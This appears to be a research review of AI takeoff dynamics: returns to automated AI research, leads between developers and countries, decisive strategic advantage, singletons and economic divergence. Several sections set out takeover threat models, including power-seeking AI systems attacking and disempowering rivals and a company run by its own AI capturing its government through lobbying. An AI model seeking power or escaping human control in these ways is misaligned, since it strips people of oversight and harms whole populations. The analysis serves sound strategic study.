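Which curve applies depends on how much progress a given increase in research buys. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, examined this in 2025 for a world in which AI does all AI research, so more efficient software gives a developer more research labour from the same chips. They asked how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If the answer is above one, each round of research makes possible a bigger next round, and progress accelerates without more chips, which is called a software intelligence explosion. At exactly one, growth is exponential and the ratio between the two developers stays the same. Below one, growth slows and the follower gains on the leader.

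In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that models of this kind treat all research labour as interchangeable. On that assumption, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates efficiency (how much research AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform) from capability (the share of research tasks it can perform at all). Higher efficiency is like having more automated researchers, while higher capability lets them do more kinds of work.

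An explosion requires returns above one on both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow down the rest. If only capability improves, the developer spreads the same chips over more tasks without gaining any researchers. An explosion doesn't require AI to automate every task, as long as the share left to people shrinks quickly enough.

Tadepalli estimated capability using data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures the longest software and research tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. The length of these tasks, measured by how long they would take a skilled person, has doubled every four to seven months. Tadepalli estimated efficiency from earlier studies of how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a fixed task.

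| Type of return | Best estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations that drew each input from its range of uncertainty. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. None of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so the 49% mostly reflects poor measurement of that rate.

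Even a return slightly above one would widen the lead only a little at first. In the long run of Tadepalli's model, a return of 1.07 means that each doubling of cumulative research, after allowing for duplicated work, raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.07, or about 5%. If technology on the model's scale initially doubled every year and two developers were three months apart, the leader's level would rise from 1.19 times the follower's to only about 1.25 times after five years. But in the model with an 18-month path, each doubling of ability doubles the growth rate. An efficiency return near the top of the range would produce acceleration at least that strong, provided capability kept pace with efficiency.

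The definition of an explosion therefore includes some cases in which nobody would gain much from a lead for years. Whether there would be one takeoff or several depends more on how far the return exceeds one than on whether it does.

### Weak links and scarce compute

Economists call a task a weak link if poor performance on it limits the overall result, however well the other tasks go. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti used a model of tasks to study AI's effect on economic growth, and Tadepalli applies nearly the same mathematics to AI research. Tadepalli's main calculation sets the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one task can replace another, at 0.61. The following table shows the resulting speed of research relative to the human staff working alone.

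| AI research labour, as a multiple of the human staff | AI can do half the tasks | AI can do 90% of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 times as fast | 11 times |
| 100 | 5.5 times | 68 times |
| Unlimited | 5.9 times | About 370 times |

A developer whose AI can do half the tasks in AI research gains little from more chips after the first tenfold increase. If its AI can do 90% of them, a further tenfold increase multiplies its research speed by six. A small lead in capability could therefore suddenly become valuable to a developer that already has many chips.

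The limits depend heavily on the elasticity. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 for the stages between writing and releasing software. At that value, unlimited AI labour would speed up research by a factor of at most 2.5 when AI can do half the tasks and 22 when it can do 90%. AI research might be more flexible than ordinary software development, since a company can change how its own laboratory works, but nobody has shown by how much.

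Experiments are a further obstacle. An AI might suggest a thousand changes to a training method in an afternoon, but the developer still needs chips to train models and find out which changes work. Whitfill and Wu raised the possibility in 2025 that compute for experiments and research labour are strong complements, so more of one would do little good without more of the other. Tadepalli's model covers only the compute that runs the automated researchers, not the compute for experiments or for training the next model, so the 49% is probably too high as a forecast of a real explosion.

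Defenders of an explosion can reply that better researchers also waste fewer experiments, because they may learn more from small training runs or spot a mistake before it ruins a large one. This would loosen the limit but not remove it, since some methods may show their value only at full scale.

Scarce compute would slow the acceleration, making a three-month head start less valuable. But it would also make the number of chips more important relative to ideas, which, unlike chips, can leak to competitors. If experiments are the bottleneck, companies such as MiniMax and Zhipu can't make up for their much smaller computing budgets by learning Anthropic's methods.

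### Later surges from chips and factories

Developers in a software explosion would eventually run out of ways to get more from the same hardware. They could then try to improve the hardware, which would take longer. A new training method can go into use within weeks, whereas a new chip has to be designed, manufactured and installed. Building more chip factories and power stations, and the machines that equip them, takes longer still.

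Each of these activities could have its own feedback loop. AI that designs better chips can run on those chips and design the next generation. AI that runs factories and controls robots can help build more factories and robots, and eventually more of everything that AI needs. Tadepalli leaves these loops out because they seem too slow to matter during a software explosion. In a 2026 paper, Davidson and colleagues treat AI as one sector in a feedback loop that runs through the whole economy.

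If the delays between the loops are long enough, the frontier could surge several times. In the model with a ceiling of 10, ability would rise quickly to 10, stay there until better chips arrived, and then rise to a new ceiling of perhaps 100. A third surge could follow once automated factories had produced far more chips. These would be separate leaps, like Hanson's growth modes. If the delays were short, the surges would merge into one long rise.

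The pauses between surges would also give rivals a chance to catch up. In the model, the leader reaches the first ceiling just after month 16 and the follower just after month 19. If the new chips came in month 28 and both developers could buy them, both would start the second surge at the same level. If the chips came in month 17, the leader would start its second surge with the follower still at 4.5. The company with the best software might not win the later surges, because it may not own any chip factories. A chipmaker that sells to everyone would give all developers the new hardware at about the same time, but a government that controlled the factories could decide who got it.

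### How much AI research AI did in 2026

Anthropic used its own models to rate its research work on a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. On more than 90% of the work, AI did at least large parts of the job under close human direction. By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for each human workday.

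These figures measure how much work AI does, which can be a poor guide to how much it speeds up research. Demirer and colleagues found this when they compared the amount of code written to the amount of software released.

The evidence on pace is mixed. In September Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. In a more recent report cited by Pistillo and colleagues, METR concluded that internal AI was probably helping Anthropic improve its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic has also announced that it may soon meet its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. Anthropic's September finding and METR's conclusion can both be right, because a model may improve quickly on well-specified tasks while other research work progresses more slowly.

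Suppose one developer is three months ahead of a rival when its AI doubles the pace of its research, and the rival's AI does the same three months later. In those three months, the leader makes six months of progress at the old rate and the rival makes three. The gap grows from three months of old-rate progress to six and then stops growing. If the old rate is 14 points a year, which is how fast the top score on Epoch AI's index has been rising, the gap would go from 3.5 points to 7. The rival would still be three months behind by the calendar. The gap in ability would keep widening if research kept accelerating.

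Human work still limits the pace of AI research. Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Removing these waits would make the sessions five times as fast, but not the research as a whole, which also has to wait for experiments. Pistillo and colleagues point out that each further step of automation brings a larger gain than the last. If people's tasks take 20% of the original time, automating everything else can make the process at most five times as fast. Halving that share to 10% raises the limit to ten times, and halving it again raises it to twenty.

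Developers who fear falling behind will therefore be tempted to remove the last human steps, which also keep people in control. Pistillo and colleagues think decisions are already passing to AI, and take the 26% as evidence. But they report that people still set the broad direction of research and approve the most important steps. A model could lead many routine projects without having much influence over what the company does next.

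No index of automation can show how strong the feedback loop is, because a developer could hand most of its research to AI and still find that each improvement took more effort than the last one saved. In a 2026 paper, Cunningham and co-authors try to measure the loop's strength more directly by estimating elasticities, the percentages by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. They also distinguish capability from efficiency. Tadepalli notes that deriving the elasticities from a model of tasks requires more assumptions than their approach but makes better use of historical data.

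### An eighteen-month takeoff

The AI Futures Project estimates that, at full speed, it would take about a year and a half to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It also estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of the next, which would take about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites these figures and uses them to study how much safety research a developer could do if it slowed down.

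The median lead between leading developers on Epoch AI's index was ten weeks. If progress were steady over an eighteen-month takeoff, a follower ten weeks behind would have covered 87% of the distance when the leader finished. But Gan assumes that progress speeds up. In his scenario, compute doubles every six months, and the AI available at the end of the takeoff speeds up research ten times as much as the AI available at the beginning, given the same compute. If quadrupling the compute doubles the speed of research, as in one of Gan's examples, the follower would be much further behind when the leader finished.

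| Lead | Follower's position when the leader finishes, steady progress | Follower's position, Gan's accelerating path |
|---|---|---|
| Ten weeks | 87% | 56% |
| Four months | 78% | 41% |
| Eight months | 56% | 21% |

The percentages measure distance along Gan's scale of capability, which has no natural units, so a system halfway along it is not necessarily half as useful or half as dangerous. The 18 months and the tenfold speed-up are also judgements, not measurements. Still, the table roughly shows how the outcome could differ between companies and countries. A company ten weeks behind would be well into its own takeoff when the leader finished, which is closer to a shared takeoff than a local one, while a country eight months behind would have barely started, at least compared with what followed.

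In all three rows, the follower has as much compute as the leader. Suppose instead that both start on the same day but the follower has a quarter of the compute, so it does research at half the leader's speed when their AI is equally good. When the leader finishes, the follower is 26% of the way along the scale, about as far as if it had started seven months late with equal compute.

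## When a lead turns into lasting dominance

In the five-developer example, the other four match the first one's leap within a year if the first doesn't interfere. A first takeoff prevents later ones only if whoever controls it can stop the other developers and does so before they catch up. Most of the published work is about whether a leader could do this, which is easier to model than whether it would choose to.

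### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

The argument that the United States must build powerful AI before China assumes that AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for enough superiority to dominate the world. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* examines this assumption on its own.

If the holder uses its advantage, the result may be a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it effectively controls the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. A moral code could also count if everyone followed it and it coordinated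 their behaviour closely enough.

A decisive lead in AI is one route to a singleton. Whoever holds the lead could use it to keep others from catching up, especially in technologies essential to the leader's own security. Countries might also create a singleton gradually, perhaps after a catastrophic war, as they created the League of Nations and the United Nations. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. Surveillance might make it permanently stable, though cryptography could make more centralised kinds harder to establish.

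A singleton would not have to hold back everyone else's AI. It could contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and might let the other four developers take off under its supervision, in which case there would be five takeoffs but still only one singleton.

### Thirty years ahead

In his 2019 essay for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo accepts Christiano's gradual takeoff, 10 to 100 times as fast as the Industrial Revolution, but still sees at least a 30% chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

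Kokotajlo begins his argument with military history. He thinks that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country would have had at least the equivalent of a 400-point chess rating advantage over the entire world of thirty years earlier. A chess player with that advantage wins about 90% of the time. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He concludes that a country thirty years ahead of its contemporaries could have taken over the world.

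If progress were ten times faster, a three-year lead would equal thirty years of progress at the old speed. If it were a hundred times faster, a lead of 0.3 years would equal the same amount. The following table applies this rule to several leads, including the ten-week median lead between developers on Epoch AI's index and the four to eight months that the AI Futures Project estimates between countries.

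| Lead | Worth at 10 times the speed | Worth at 100 times the speed | Speed-up that makes it worth 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten weeks | 2 years | 19 years | 156 times |
| Four months | 3 years | 33 years | 90 times |
| Six months | 5 years | 50 years | 60 times |
| Eight months | 7 years | 67 years | 45 times |
| Three years | 30 years | 300 years | 10 times |

By this standard, the usual lead between companies would be too short even at the top of Christiano's range. Kokotajlo's scenario looks stronger than it is because of an arithmetic error. In the scenario, leaks and sales cut the leader's advantage from a year to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the speed, six months equals only 5 to 50 years.

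The thirty-year threshold is also a guess, and Kokotajlo says he is not a historian. A modern army sent back thirty years in time would surprise everyone it met, but a country that fell thirty years behind during a takeoff would have some warning and might have nuclear weapons.

Kokotajlo also answers the objection that a project could get far ahead only by innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. He imagines projects that each publish some of their ideas and keep others private. Every project can use its own private ideas and all the public ones. Suppose there are 900 public ideas, the leader has 100 private ones and the next project has 50. The leader can use 1,000 ideas and its rival 950, even if other people discovered nearly all of them.

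He thought a company could go on hoarding for several years. Leaks and spying would not become 10 to 100 times faster just because research did, and investors will sometimes tolerate long losses. By his account, DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year. England had tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home by law, but he attributed this to whole economies leaking far more than AI projects do.

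### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

A few months later, Kokotajlo found a mistake in his argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 150 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 50 ideas a year, so the lead is three years. If research everywhere becomes ten times faster but the leader still has only 150 private ideas, the rival needs just 0.3 years to catch up. The leader would need 1,500 private ideas to stay three years ahead.

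Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If a strong wind, representing public discoveries, provides 90% of both cars' acceleration, the distance grows only slightly and the time gap shrinks dramatically. The earlier model of two developers three months apart, in which the ratio of their abilities kept growing, has no equivalent of the wind because each developer makes all its own progress.

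Faster progress shortens the lead a project needs for dominance, as Kokotajlo had said, but it can shorten the project's actual lead by just as much. In the example, the leader's initial three-year lead is worth only 0.3 years at the new speed. To be three years ahead at that speed, which is worth thirty years at the old one, the leader must increase its private stock tenfold. Kokotajlo concludes that if the leader makes only a small part of the world's progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one in the twentieth century.

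He now thinks a decisive strategic advantage becomes less likely the more widely a takeoff is spread. He still thinks a company would probably gain one if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. If the company keeps all its discoveries secret and nobody else makes them, it gains roughly thirty years' worth of private progress while the world makes a hundred years' worth. The world would make that much progress in ten years at ten times the old speed, or in one year at a hundred times. A company with a 10% share would need three times as long to gain the same amount of private progress.

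These figures leave out leaks and independent discovery, which both shorten a lead. A reader suggested that spying might speed up much less than research, which would make hoarding easier than in the past. Kokotajlo agreed and thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely this time than in earlier accelerations, but he was unsure whether slower leaks would outweigh the effect he had missed.

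### Attack time against defence time

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model how AI systems that seek power and pursue their own goals would fight each other. A lead alone, even one worth thirty years, does not explain how the leader would defeat a rival. They use "takeoff" in a narrower sense, for the time between a system coming into existence and becoming both free to act and able to plan an attack or a defence. An attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival that has not completed its defence.

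Let *T* be the takeoff time, *L* the lag between the two systems, *A* the time needed for an attack and *D* the time needed for a defence. Counting from the start of its takeoff, the leader can attack after *T* + *A*. The follower starts later, so its defence is ready after *L* + *T* + *D*. The leader wins if

*T* + *A* < *L* + *T* + *D*, or simply *A* < *L* + *D*.

In their example, an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51 (they give no units, so this report uses days for convenience). The leader attacks 100 days after its takeoff ends, one day before the follower's defence is ready. Suppose both systems have less access to resources, so attack and defence each take 50% longer while the lag stays the same. The attack then comes on day 150, but the follower has been safe since day 51 + 75 = 126.

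The first case is so close that any slowdown of more than 2% would save the follower. But if attack and defence both became ten times faster, the attack would come on day 10 and the defence would not be ready until day 56. The same lag could therefore be fatal when attacks take a week, even though it hardly matters when they take a year.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein illustrate the same sensitivity with probabilities. If the lag averages 60 days, an attack averages 6 days and a defence averages 3, with only small variation, the leader is almost certain to win. If the lag averages 15 days and an attack averages 30, the leader's chance of winning is about 0.3%. Nobody has measured these quantities for advanced AI.

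If a defence takes longer than an attack, the leader wins however short its lead. Research on cybersecurity suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides make only a small effort. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each find one at random. There is a 99% chance that the defender has missed the flaw the attacker found. If the defender finds and repairs 95 flaws, that chance falls to 5%. Developers could improve the follower's chances by making many of these repairs before takeoff, perhaps with AI that repairs flaws automatically.

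In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) argues that rivals need only enough power to resist the leader, which usually takes less time to acquire than dominance. In the model's terms, Wu expects *D* to be shorter than *A*, but the cybersecurity research supports this only for well-funded defenders. Wu adds that some competitors may work in secret, and a leader can't attack a rival it doesn't know about, however fast its weapons are.

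### Why the length of the takeoff drops out

If both takeoffs last equally long, the takeoff time appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out. This seems to contradict the earlier argument that a lead matters more when a takeoff is short. But if the follower's takeoff took 30 days longer, perhaps because its developer spent more time on safety, those days would be added to the lag.

The model also assumes that a completed defence always works and an incomplete one always fails, so the attacker's ability makes no difference once the times are fixed. That ability would matter a great deal in an earlier example from Bostrom. A takeoff lasts a year, with most of the gain in the last three months, and one project leads by six months. The leader becomes strongly superintelligent three months before the follower's own progress accelerates, and Bostrom infers that the leader has a decisive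 strategic advantage. In the model, a follower that had somehow completed a defence by then would be safe.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of a takeoff could affect the result if the chance of victory depended on relative strength. One formula they suggest for the leader's chance is

*C*₁^*m* / (*C*₁^*m* + *C*₂^*m*),

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the computing power that leader and follower spend on the conflict, and *m* sets how much an advantage counts. As a rough illustration, replace computing power with ability and let *m* be 2. In the earlier model of an accelerating takeoff, a constant three-month lead raised the ratio of abilities from 1.17 to 4 in seventeen months. The leader's chance of victory would rise from 58% to 94%. This version seems more realistic, since a defence that stops an equal may not stop a far more capable attacker.

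### More rivals, and deals between them

A leader with several rivals has to defeat all of them to end up alone. Suppose it attacks the other four developers' systems one at a time, and each attack takes 100 days and each defence takes 50. The table shows days from the end of the leader's takeoff.

| Target | Attack | Defence ready if developers are three months apart | Defence ready if they are ten weeks apart |
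|---|---|---|---|
| Second developer | Day 100 | Day 141 | Day 120 |
| Third developer | Day 200 | Day 232 | Day 190 |
| Fourth developer | Day 300 | Day 323 | Day 260 |
| Fifth developer | Day 400 | Day 414 | Day 330 |

With three-month gaps, every attack succeeds and only the leader remains. With ten-week gaps, the leader defeats the second developer's system but reaches the third ten days too late, and four systems survive. The leader could attack all its rivals at once, but it would have to divide its resources. A single attack might still defeat several systems if they shared the same flaw, so differences in design help protect them.

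The leader may also be unsure that it is the leader. A system that prepares an attack without defending itself could lose everything to an unknown rival that was ready to attack first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect this uncertainty to make every system more inclined to defend itself.

They also consider what an attacker stands to lose. Suppose the leader values victory at 100, leaving its rivals alone at 60 and a failed attack at 40. Attacking is worthwhile if the chance of success is above

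(60 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 1/3.

If retaliation and lost trade reduce the value of a failed attack to zero, the chance of success must exceed 60% for the attack to be worthwhile. If a failed attack is no worse than leaving the rivals alone, any chance of success is enough. More rivals would probably make failure worse, because more of them could impose sanctions.

The basic model assumes that the two sides can't reach a deal, although fighting is wasteful and they should often be able to find one that both prefer. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this assumption with James Fearon's work on the causes of war, which found that bargaining can fail when each side has private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or when a side can't be trusted to keep its promises. They think both problems would arise. After a follower made concessions, the leader could still gain by attacking, and waiting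 might improve its chances. They allow that the leader might keep a bargain if it gained enough from trade, in which case several systems would survive.

### Economies that pull apart

A leader might become dominant without attacking anyone, by growing so fast that others could no longer compete. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models this for two competing economies, which can be countries or blocs of countries but not companies. The leader has a decisive economic advantage when the normal workings of the two economies keep widening its lead, and nothing the follower can realistically do would restore the balance in time.

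The model tracks several gaps between the leader and the follower.

| Gap | What narrows it | What widens it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of AI technology | Imitation and the spread of knowledge | Experience from using AI, and possibly AI that improves AI |
| Use of AI in the economy | Saturated markets, cheaper adoption for followers and hardware shortages | Better technology |
| Hardware capacity | The follower's investment and new suppliers | Higher income, which pays for more hardware |

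The model also includes a gap in other capital, such as buildings and ordinary machines. Slow investment delays the growth of the income gap, but it can't reverse a widening gap in technology.

The simplest version assumes ample hardware and fast investment. Let *x* be the gap in technology and *z* the gap in use, measured on a logarithmic scale so that zero means equality. After the leader's initial advantages have faded,

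d*x*/d*t* = *px* + *bz* and d*z*/d*t* = *cx* + *qz*.

Here *p* and *q* are each gap's effect on its own growth, and each is negative when its gap tends to close by itself. The coefficient *b* is how much wider use improves technology, and *c* is how much better technology increases use. Both gaps close over time if *p* + *q* is negative and *pq* is greater than *bc*.

For example, let *p* and *q* both be −0.2 and let *b* and *c* both be 0.9. By itself, each gap would shrink at 20% a year. But each also adds 90% of its size to the other every year, so if the two are equally large, both grow at a net rate of 70% a year. Experience improves the technology and better technology encourages more use, so the leader pulls away even though its technology leaks. In another of Sytsma's examples, *p* and *q* are −0.25, *b* is 0.05 and *c* is 0.1. The follower catches up because *pq*, at 0.0625, is larger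 than *bc*, at 0.005.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can't use more AI than its hardware can run, which slows it down at first. But its higher income lets it buy more hardware, gain more experience and earn still more. If *r* is the effect of the hardware gap on its own growth, and *m* the effect of the income gap on hardware, the gaps widen when *bm* is greater than *p*(*r* + *m*). With *p* and *r* at −0.2, *b* at 0.9 and *m* at 0.1, *bm* is 0.09 and *p*(*r* + *m*) is 0.02, so the gaps widen. In that case the shortage helps the leader stay ahead, because the follower can't afford to build as quickly.

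Sytsma ran 4,000 twenty-year simulations, drawing most of the inputs at random from wide ranges. The leader's initial advantages lasted between three months and two years. In about 21% of the runs, the gaps tended to close. The table gives the share of runs in which the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's.

| Duration of initial advantages | Fast investment | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|
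| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

In this model, an intelligence explosion is sufficient but not necessary for a decisive economic advantage. An intelligence explosion corresponds to a positive *p*, meaning that better technology directly speeds up the leader's further progress, and over the simulated ranges this always makes the gaps grow. The other feedbacks can be strong enough without it. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 82 had no intelligence explosion. Reinvestment in hardware was the main cause in 80 of those, and the loop between use and technology was the main cause in the other two.

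The simulations can't show how likely any of this is. Sytsma drew *p* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of the runs had an intelligence explosion built in. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without one, a little over half converged, and only about one in eighteen reached a hundredfold gap. In runs where the gap grew without reaching a hundredfold, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after twenty years. The model also leaves out any tendency for catching up to get easier as the gap widens, which could stop it from growing.

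A follower's chances of preventing a hundredfold gap depended on what caused the gap. In one set of tests, the follower restricted the leader's access to advanced chips and slowed the leader's technology and hardware growth once the leader was five times richer. The strongest version of this intervention prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of those with one. The intervention worked better when the follower acted earlier.

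One economy could gain a decisive economic advantage even if its companies share the takeoff. Sytsma also distinguishes wealth from the power to coerce. Still, a bloc with a hundred times its rival's income could spend an amount equal to the rival's entire income on weapons by using just 1% of its own.

### What could stop a leader

Followers could combine against the leader. If four rivals each had 50 private ideas, all different, together they would have 200 against the leader's 100. They could also refuse to share their discoveries with a leader that hoarded its own. In his essay for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo replied that AI research depends on rare, gifted people talking face to face, which makes it harder to pool than trade is. That argument is less convincing for computing power, which companies can share by contract. He also argued that a successful coalition is another project, and might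 itself gain a decisive strategic advantage. A coalition could therefore stop the first developer and still leave one group in charge, though its members would have to share control.

A coalition also takes time to organise. Governments might manage it over several years while a rival economy grew, but they could hardly do it during a ten-day attack. To counter an attack that fast, the coalition would have to exist beforehand and have some way of noticing that a member or an outsider had pulled ahead. Sytsma's model has no alliances, so it can't measure how much they would help.

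The leader's dependence on other companies' chips also gives others only limited power over it. Suppliers can refuse new orders, and governments can block exports, but the leader's existing data centres would keep running. In the earlier example, the machines that trained a model could run about 116,000 copies of it without any new chips. A leader that needed several more generations of hardware to become dominant would be much more vulnerable to a supply cutoff than one that needed only a few weeks on its existing machines.

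States are a further obstacle for a company. According to *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Christiano agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that the company might use AI-supported lobbying and activism to take over its government without fighting it. He was usually imagining a company already controlled by its own AI.

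A government that acted in time could nationalise the leading developer, force it to share its work, or merge all the country's developers into one project. Any of these would stop the developer from dominating its own country, but could strengthen the country against foreign rivals.

A leader may also decide not to use its advantage. During its four years as the only nuclear power, the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or stop the Soviet bomb programme. Bostrom doubted that an AI would hold back for the same reasons as a human organisation, whose members may be uncertain or unable to agree. Wu finds this plausible but notes that an AI with several goals might have better uses for its resources than world domination. Restraint prevents dominance only if it lasts as long as the lead, and a leader that expects a follower to overtake it and attack has a reason to attack while it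 is still ahead.

A leader could prevent further takeoffs without otherwise ruling the world. Kokotajlo suggested that a project with a well-aligned AI might decline to take over and instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects. Inspectors who could find and shut down every important data centre would be enough to keep the other four developers at 10.
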